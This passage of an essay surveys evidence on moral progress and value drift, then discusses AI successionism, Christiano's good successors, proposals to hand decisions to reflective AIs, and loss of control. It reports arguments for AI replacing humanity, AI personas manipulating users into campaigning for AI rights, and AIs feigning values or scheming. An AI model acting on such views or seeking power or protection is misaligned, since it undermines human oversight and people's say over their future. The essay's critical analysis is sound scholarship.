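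A random walk can also have momentum, so that a value that happens to start rising tends to keep rising and looks as if it has a destination. Schwitzgebel would deal with this by comparing different cultures, since momentum alone gives no reason to expect them to move in the same direction. But cultures conquer and copy one another, so ten countries that inherited their laws from one empire are closer to one independent case than to ten.

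Even if values really do move in one direction, they aren't necessarily improving morally. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that capitalism might be driving the trend. One of Schwitzgebel's readers proposed that large groups that cooperate defeat smaller ones, so loyalty spreads from clans to tribes to nations. Many people would like that result, but it would have come about because the larger groups won.

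Researchers have begun to measure how values change over shorter periods, though nobody has data on 26 values across thousands of years. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it was to do 15 things in 10 situations, such as flirting in a job interview or singing in a library. For 26 of the societies, they could compare the answers with a survey from twenty years earlier. Norms had become more permissive overall, but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The researchers had predicted the greater strictness about inconsiderate behaviour, from a theory that economic development makes people care more about individuals. But they had expected vulgar behaviour to become more acceptable as concern about purity declined.

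This is decent evidence of a shared direction, since it would be surprising if 26 societies had each changed at random. But two surveys twenty years apart can't rule out momentum, and participants in the newer one were 27 on average and often students. It is also unclear whether more tolerance of singing in libraries is an improvement.

### Learning the truth or getting richer

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that attitudes to war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage and colonisation have moved in the same direction for centuries in nearly every society. He concludes that this change is not random and that people are slowly discovering objective moral truths.

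In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson accepts that recent trends have mostly been steady. His drift is therefore not a random walk. A river can carry an empty boat steadily in one direction, though nobody is steering. He rejects Huemer's explanation because he thinks moral learning would look different in three ways:

- **Pace:** Moral beliefs should change fastest when people are getting the most new evidence or doing the most thinking. If they have changed faster in the last two centuries, there should have been more of one or the other.
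- **Place:** People who know what others believe should learn from them, so learning could explain the world's average opinion but not much of the difference between countries.
- **Predictability:** A rational person who can foresee that next year's evidence will turn her further against torture should turn further against it now. Her future changes of mind should therefore be unpredictable, and a steady trend counts against learning.

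The condition about pace is the easiest to meet, since literacy and universities have spread enormously. Oddly, under Hanson's condition about predictability, a trend is evidence against improvement, whereas Schwitzgebel would count it as evidence for improvement. But Hanson's condition applies to ideal reasoners. A steady trend can also occur when stubborn people learn slowly. Societies took decades to accept that smoking was dangerous, because smokers were attached to their habit and tobacco companies wanted to protect their profits.

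Hanson's own explanation is wealth. He reports that one of the two main factors that distinguish national values is closely associated with average income. Nations score higher on this factor as they get richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in the factor. But within a nation, richer people don't score higher than poorer people. He also points out that Huemer's argument requires societies to have converged, and it isn't obvious that they disagree less now than they did thousands of years ago.

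The philosopher Nathan Cofnas accepts that cultures have converged on liberal values but doesn't think they are discovering the truth. Many people support these values out of self-interest, and prosperous societies suppress violence and make it easier to feel empathy. He argues that evolution gave us empathy for reasons that have nothing to do with moral truth, so convergence on liberalism by itself supports neither realism nor anti-realism.

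If circumstances change values, they should also be able to reverse those changes. Chang, Chiang and Wang (2025), in *Under renovation*, analysed about 459 million texts from Reddit, covering 63 months from the start of the recession in late 2007. When economic stress was rising, people associated morality more with authority and hierarchy, and less with fairness and equality. Reddit's users were not typical of humanity, and words are only a rough guide to values, but we would expect this result from Hanson's explanation.

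When wealth changes people's values, the change may still be an improvement. A hungry man who becomes generous after eating may be closer to the person he wants to be. But if he is generous only when he is well fed, his children should be careful about relying on his generosity in a famine. Predecessors who admire the values of rich successors have a similar reason for caution, since those values may depend on the wealth.

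Hanson's claim that argument matters little is harder to assess. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give moral reasoning an important role in *A Better Ape* (2022). But philosophers who examined the evidence for such a role found that it supported none of the assumptions that view needs. They concluded that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress, which leaves Hanson's claim unproven too.

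### Changes with and without a direction

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thinks some values have improved while others have only changed. He argues that the clearest improvements benefited people whom others had treated badly. In his view, nearly everyone in history would have agreed that it is better for someone not to be a slave if that person would benefit from freedom and society would not be harmed. Most defenders of slavery claimed either that slaves were better off as slaves, which was almost always false, or that slavery benefited others enough to justify it. Abolition was therefore an improvement partly by standards that many earlier people already held.

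Other changes have no such direction. People in the past might be horrified that we rarely see our second cousins and gossip about celebrities instead of neighbours. Someone from a culture of honour might admit that courts are fairer than duels, and still ask how we became so meek. Armstrong also mentions pairs of virtues that conflict, such as pride and humility, or honesty and tact. Cultures balance them differently, and he sees no reason to think they are getting better at it.

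He expects people to keep finding better ways to benefit one another as knowledge and resources grow, while values of the other kind keep moving away from ours. If he is right, predecessors could reasonably expect to dislike their successors' family life and still trust them about medicine for the poor.

One commenter objected that many slaveholders also valued their way of life for its own sake. William Harris, whom Mississippi sent to Georgia in 1860 to argue for secession, said his state would rather see all its white people die than live as the equals of black people. Another defender of slavery wrote that white skin was a title of nobility even for the poorest white man. As with Aristotle, if such people valued rank for its own sake, correcting their factual errors would not have been enough.

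Armstrong replied that someone who values close families usually wants other people to have them too, and that he saw nothing similar in slavery. He conceded that people could come to value racism for itself. This is a serious concession because his question about slavery assumes that freedom does society no harm, and Harris would have counted equality as an enormous harm. A weaker form of Armstrong's distinction still holds. Abolition gave slaves something that they and their owners both wanted for themselves, whereas the decline of visits to second cousins didn't give anyone such an obvious benefit.

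The commenter also suggested that the weakening of extended families may not be random, because strong local loyalties can encourage nepotism and organised crime. A change can look random because nobody has worked out what purpose it served.

### The illusion of moral decline

A random walk makes the distant past look worse than the present, but most people think the recent past was better. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 questions about moral change that pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most people said morality had declined, and they were about as likely to say so at the start of the period as at the end. The result was similar for 58 questions asked of 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

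To find out whether morality really had declined, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. They found 107, which about 4.5 million people had answered between 1965 and 2020. Many were about specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue or had been mugged. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. Because people's answers differ so much within any one year, this result is compatible with a slow change in the average answer, but not with a collapse.

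They propose that two biases combine to create the illusion. People hear more about bad behaviour than good, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look good. If so, the illusion should disappear for times that people can't remember. In one of their experiments, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7:

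| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| When the participant was 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Participants apparently thought that people had been about equally good until roughly the time the participants were born. In another experiment, participants thought that the individuals they knew had become better over fifteen years, but that people in general had become worse. These results fit the explanation, but other causes could also produce them.

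Predecessors therefore seem to be poor judges of whether their successors are less kind or honest, even though both share these standards. Old age isn't the main problem, since young and old people reported about the same decline per year. Older people reported a larger total decline only because they were comparing times further apart.

The surveys provide much less evidence about value drift. Mastroianni and Gilbert left out topics whose moral importance had changed a lot, such as men holding doors open for women, and topics on which people strongly disagreed, such as going to church. This made sense because they wanted to measure ordinary decency, but drift would be easiest to see in those topics. A grandmother who is wrong that young people are unkind may still be right that they no longer share her idea of a good marriage.

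Some evidence does point to a real decline. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, which combines many earlier studies, reports that empathy fell among these students between 2009 and 2019, and cites a fall among American students between 1979 and 2009. Lower measured empathy doesn't necessarily mean less decent behaviour, but it is a reason not to dismiss every complaint about the young as an illusion.

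### Progress without moral facts

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer defends moral progress without relying on moral realism. He argues that social change is biased towards improvement, although it has no final goal and improvement is not guaranteed.

His explanation relies on cultural evolution, as Hanson's does. Each generation learns its norms from the one before, and some norms are more likely than others to be passed on. Growing societies have to cooperate with more people, so they tend to give more of them moral standing. Scientists discredit false beliefs about differences between groups, and social movements demand rights. Some people try new ways of living and show that an old restriction wasn't necessary. Institutions such as courts then preserve the gains, so society can improve without individuals becoming wiser.

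Sauer also rejects a common argument for moral realism, that only moral truth could explain why cultures have come to agree. He thinks they agreed about the basics all along, so there is no convergence to explain. He therefore disagrees with Huemer, who thinks learning has brought cultures closer to agreement, and with Hanson, who thinks human values can change almost without limit.

If Sauer is right, predecessors can have some trust in their successors without believing in moral facts. But he describes the changes his mechanisms produce as the ones "we want to see", and an anti-realist has to say who "we" are. The group can include Aristotle and his slaves if all humans share the same basic values, but it may include only people like Sauer if values vary as much as Hanson thinks.

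Sauer's slogan, that things refuse to be mismanaged for long, comes from an essay by Emerson. In Emerson's examples, a government that taxes too heavily collects nothing, and juries won't convict when punishments are too harsh. These checks work because taxpayers and jurors can resist. Chickens can't resist in these ways, so any improvement in how people treat them has to come from people who care about them.

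## What each standard says about AI successors

Unlike chickens, which can't refuse to live under human control, humans may still be able to refuse to hand the world to AI. Some people think humans shouldn't refuse. *Successionism* is the view that replacing humanity with AI would be acceptable or desirable, at least under some conditions. Successionists disagree about the conditions. For example, Hanson's argument relies on AIs being humanity's descendants, and Shiller's relies on AIs having better lives than humans.

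### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises meetings about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. His main requirement is consciousness, which he compares to a flame that humanity carries. He thinks that if AIs could carry the flame further and have better experiences than any of ours, we should let them. He also wants a successor to keep expanding its *potentia*, his word for all the powers that help living things persist.

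Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes a meeting that Faggella held in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, although only some people would survive. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if nobody survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

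Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view, but an invitation-only event is weak evidence of how common it is, and one speaker there, the former congressman Brad Carson, wanted AI to remain a tool. According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, the writer David A. Price calls people in the technology industry who accept humanity's replacement "cheerful apocalyptics". The word "secretly" in that title doesn't fit Faggella, who defends the view on stage.

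Samuel replies, much as Bernard Williams did, that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. But she is dissatisfied with humanism that finds value only in people as they are now. Humans have always changed, and farming, for example, altered the shape of our jaws. She wants humanists to offer their own account of what people should become. Her argument explains why people may refuse to be replaced, but it doesn't show that a world of happy AIs would be worthless, since many things would be valuable to the AIs.

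An online critic of successionism separates the claim that AIs should make the important decisions from the claim that they could replace humans as the beings whose experiences make the world matter. The two are easy to confuse, but a retired couple might happily let an AI manage their savings without wanting it to go on holiday in their place.

### Where the ape analogy fails

Unlike the apes, people can delay AI, study it or refuse to build some kinds of it, so we can hold them responsible for what they choose. But a few companies and governments have far more influence over these choices than everyone else.

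People also design AIs and train them on human writing, which gives humans a chance to pass on their values deliberately. The attempt may fail, because an AI could learn to express those values without holding them.

People who build powerful AIs may have to live with them, so whether the succession is good *for* the predecessors matters much more than it did with the ancestral apes. We can also find out what the predecessors value more easily, because we can ask them instead of imagining an ape turned into a genius.

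### Four futures

The table compares four possible outcomes and leaves out how each one comes about. "Our values" means those of people alive today.

| Standard | AI serves flourishing humans | Humans live among AIs with good lives | Only AIs remain, with good lives | Only AIs remain, feeling nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and spread | Good: humans survive and can spread | Good: humans survive, and AIs carry on their culture too | Bad if genes must survive; good if culture is enough | The same, because feeling doesn't affect the count |
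| Other species | Depends on how humans treat them | Depends on how humans and AIs treat them | Depends on how AIs treat them | Depends on how AIs treat them |
| Our values | Good: people keep most of what they care about | Good, if people keep enough say over their lives | Probably bad by present values; unclear after reflection | Bad: the successors enjoy nothing |
| Kinship | Good: our own kind continues | Good: our own kind continues | Bad, unless the AIs count as kin | Bad, unless shared culture alone makes kin |
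| Impartial value | Good, unless the AIs suffer | Good: both groups have good lives | Good, and perhaps best if there are enough AIs | The AIs' lives add nothing |
| Successors' verdict | Good, if later humans are glad | Good, if both groups are glad | Good, if the AIs are glad | Unclear: they may be unable to be glad |
| **Agreement** | Five can call it good; other species may lose | Five can call it good; other species may lose | Little agreement | Only survival clearly allows a good verdict, if culture is enough |

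The shared future does well partly because it is defined as one in which both humans and AIs have good lives. In practice, the two groups might compete for land and energy. The future in which AI serves humans could also be much worse than it looks. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 5 each and rely on a trillion AIs with a welfare of −0.1 each. Total welfare is then 50 billion − 100 billion = −50 billion, so an impartial judge would call this future bad.

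People disagree about the future with only happy AIs partly because they imagine the replacement differently. The same online critic compares it to replacing a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones. A commenter objected that this would obviously be a worse forest, and described a better one, with climbable redwoods, peaches, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The commenter would gladly replace some poorer forests with it, but not all of them, because variety is valuable too. If we feel the same way about humans and AIs, we have a reason to prefer the shared future even if the AIs would live better lives than ours.

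AIs that feel nothing could be worse than no successors at all if they spread through space and took over worlds where other beings would have lived. Aliens would then be in the same position as the mammoths.

### Whether AIs can feel

From the outside, a world of happy AIs might look just like a world of AIs that feel nothing. Asking the AIs wouldn't settle it, because there are strong reasons for them to give either answer, whether or not it is true. Jan Kulveit points out in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that an AI persona can gain people's protection by claiming to be conscious, while companies often instruct their AIs to deny it.

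Researchers have therefore begun to look inside the systems. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns representing particular concepts into the internal workings of the company's Claude models, and asked the models whether they noticed anything. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that they have limited access to their own internal states, but Lindsey said it doesn't show that they are conscious.

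Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues published a survey of 582 AI researchers the same year. The median estimate was a 25% chance that AIs with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100. There is no accepted test for subjective experience, so these opinions mainly show that many experts take the possibility seriously.

### Christiano's good successors

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asks which unaligned AIs would be good successors. He calls an AI *aligned* if it is trying to do what the people it works for want. An unaligned AI pursues its own aims, which might be very good or worthless. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0 and an aligned AI scores 1, a good successor must score more than 0.9.

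Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by not building an aligned one. He thought further reflection might change his estimate to 0% or to more than 90%. If every unaligned AI recovered 25% of the value, none would be a good successor. But the average would also be 25% if one in four recovered all of it and the rest recovered none, and then it would matter a great deal which kind people built.

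Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Few people would be happy if an automated PepsiCo spread through the universe, maximising something like profit. He considers both comparisons poor, but the corporate one is a useful reminder that people may build AIs for purposes that are worth little once there are no customers.

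Christiano also distinguishes whether an AI's welfare matters from whether we should be glad when it gets what it wants. We ought to be kind to dogs, for example, but that doesn't mean they should plan our cities. He worries that people will overlook this difference when developers can make AIs that are very good at attracting sympathy. He also worries about the opposite mistake, because humans are capable of being terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy.

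To show that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano imagines people simulating a planet like Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then show its inhabitants the real world and put them in charge. The inhabitants have their own aims, but they evolved much as we did. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another inside someone else's simulation. Christiano thinks this would be better for everyone than a 10% chance of extinction.

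Some civilisations would cheat by accepting a new world without giving up their old one. People should therefore release only a civilisation that would do the same for others. That civilisation must also be selective, because if it would hand its world to anybody, it might hand it to a cheat. One participant in a discussion of the idea objected that people can't fully simulate a civilisation that is itself simulating another, unless each is smaller than the one before. Christiano replied that people could show the simulated inhabitants a fake result and watch how they responded. The participant still thought predicting an alien society might be as hard as aligning an AI.

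Christiano admits that this is a hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. His example is a good argument against the claim that no unaligned AI could be a good successor, but we can learn little from it about AIs that companies train on text. Another reader objected that if we trust the simulated people because we expect them to be decent, we are still relying on them to share some of our values. That seems right. The example suggests that successors might not have to share all our aims, but it doesn't remove the need for some agreement.

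He would strongly prefer an aligned AI even if people knew how to build an unaligned one that was probably a good successor, because an aligned AI would let them keep thinking before they did anything irreversible. He regards a good successor as a fallback in case alignment proves too difficult. That reasoning holds only if whoever controls the aligned AI keeps the options open, and an AI aligned with a dictator might close them very quickly.

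### Handing decisions to reflective AIs

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous blogger expects future AIs to be more virtuous than people, more intelligent and much faster. They should also be *reflective*, meaning that good moral arguments can change their values. The blogger fears that people will otherwise lock in the moral mistakes of the twenty-first century, such as ignoring the suffering of wild animals.

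If there are moral truths, the AIs would try to discover and follow them. If not, they would look for a compromise among the views people would hold after reflection, weighting each by its support. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future based on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future nobody steered would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The unsteered future would then be worth less than 1% of the best one. Much of the urgency comes from these guesses, because there would be far less reason to take the risk if an unsteered future were worth half as much as the best one.

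Before people hand over most decisions, the AIs would have to meet six conditions:

- **Alignment:** There is strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming.
- **Philosophical ability:** They want to find moral truths and can reason about them very well.
- **No lock-in:** They remain willing to change their values when they learn more.
- **Coherence:** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
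- **Intelligence:** They are far better than people at the decisions in question.
- **Testing:** They have already done well with less important decisions, such as running a company.

According to Bentham's Bulldog, today's AIs fail the coherence condition. Philosophical ability may be the hardest to check. The blogger compares a human veto over wise AIs to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But a beginner can see who wins a chess game, while no such result would show whether an AI was right to say that we should remove all predators from the wild. Philosophers could judge the AI's reasoning, and governments could require leading AIs from several companies to agree. However, AIs that learned from much the same writing might agree because they all made the same mistake.

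Past moral change also gives little evidence that reasoning leads to better values. Beings designed to act on good arguments might do better than humans, who often ignore them, but nobody has seen that happen on a large scale.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that a handoff would disenfranchise humans by arguing that nearly all future minds may be digital, so denying them power would disenfranchise far more beings. Giving huge numbers of digital minds equal votes would itself produce a handoff, but people could decide not to create so many. Without a limit, a company might win an election by copying one sympathetic voter a billion times. The blogger favours strict rules about who may build powerful AIs. Such rules would help prevent this, but whoever enforced them would largely decide who the voters were.

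The most attractive part of the proposal is a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs direct what happens elsewhere. Someone partial to humans would see humanity keep a home, and an impartial judge could still hope for vast numbers of good lives. Bentham's Bulldog also wants any early handoff to include a legal way for humans to take back control. Both safeguards depend on the AIs keeping their word once they are stronger than we are.

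### How the succession happens

Two successions can produce the same world by very different routes. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad if it made people suffer or killed them against their will. Beyond that, Torres describes three main positions:

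- *Equivalence views* hold that extinction is bad only because of what happens to people while they are going extinct.
- *Further-loss views* hold that it is also bad because of what the world loses afterwards, such as future happiness, science or singing.
- *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that the world would be better without humans, though most people who hold them condemn killing anyone to bring this about.

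Suppose a superintelligent AI uses honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. On an equivalence view, this need not be bad, but Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. If the AI instead kills everyone with engineered diseases, people on all sides can condemn it. Torres broadly accepts the equivalence view but still wants to prevent such a catastrophe, because it would kill more than eight billion people. Knowing that humanity was ending might also cause despair that an ordinary disaster wouldn't.

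People who agree that we should avoid human extinction may mean different things by the term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, an AI could kill every *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction. Torres focuses on AIs that would have no moral value of their own. If the successors had good lives, further-loss views would differ. A total utilitarian might think the AIs' happiness made up for the loss, but someone who mourned the loss of human singing would not.

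Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, objects that Torres accuses philosophers and bioethicists of neglecting the subject but hasn't properly reviewed their work. A search for "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework" found 259 results. The objection to Torres's sweeping claim is fair, but the number of results doesn't show that any of those works answered the question. Vilaça also objects that Torres relies on imagined disasters instead of evidence about which threats are likely. Such evidence matters for deciding how to spend money on preventing extinction, but it matters less for Torres's distinction, which would apply equally to extinction by a virus.

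Vilaça has a personal stake in the last complaint, because Torres had labeled his and Lavazza's paper on artificial successors "digital eugenics". Vilaça answers that the paper considers such successors only for the case where humanity is already doomed. He is right that planning for that case is very different from wanting to replace healthy humans.

### Who could consent for humanity

A couple can decide to have no children without asking anyone else. If enough couples did this to halve the population every thirty years, it would fall from eight billion to zero in about a thousand years. This could happen without anyone voting for extinction, and people could change their minds until quite late.

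A single decision to hand over the world is harder to justify. If 90% of people voted for a change that would kill everyone, more than 800 million people would die without having agreed to it. A majority's right to set taxes for the minority doesn't extend to giving up their lives. Requiring everyone to agree would let one person block the change, and babies still couldn't consent. The staff of an AI company have no better claim to decide for humanity than anyone else.

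Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who wanted to replace humanity would probably have to use force or trickery. He notes that GPT-4o personas have already persuaded some people to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights. More capable AIs could presumably persuade many more, so a vote in favour of AI might not be good evidence of what voters would want on reflection. He also says people today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all potential humans. This argument is less convincing, because if potential people had a right to exist, every couple who decided against another child would be wronging someone.

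Partial handovers are easier to justify. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control of an AI and still control what they care about, such as their food supply and friendships. They can also let an AI run the railways and remain in control, as long as they can change the goals the railways serve. But if nobody could ever reverse a handover, people might get everything they had asked for and still have lost control, because they could no longer ask for anything different.

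### Whether successionism is only a comfort

Kulveit suggests that successionism spreads because it relieves painful tensions. People who build AI want to think of themselves as good, yet many know the arguments that their work could end in disaster. They may also be sad that machines will outdo them, or afraid of being on the wrong side of history. Believing that AIs are our rightful heirs lets them see themselves as heroes and the disaster as progress. He expects people close to AI development to feel the most pressure to believe this.

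This is plausible, but he doesn't test it. Even if successionism proved most common in AI companies, that could be because those companies attract people who already admire machines, or because their staff know something that others don't. One commenter doubted that most successionists had ever felt the dread that the view is supposed to relieve. Another thought someone could write a very similar essay about why people come to worry about AI safety.

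We also can't tell much about whether a belief is true from how comforting it is. A shopkeeper who wants to go home early may be too quick to believe that no more customers are coming, and still be correct. If Kulveit is right, many AI researchers' acceptance of successionism is poor evidence for it, because they might have accepted it even if it were false. That doesn't refute an argument such as Shiller's, whose premises don't depend on whether anyone finds them comforting.

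For most of the essay, Kulveit sets aside whether successionism is true, though he believes it is false and dangerous. In an appendix, he argues that humans could still become much wiser, individually and together, so any decision to hand over to AI should wait until they have. One commenter thought this conceded too much. The commenter guessed that most humans wouldn't want their descendants to dwindle to nothing while AI prospered, even if humans were already as intelligent as they could ever be.
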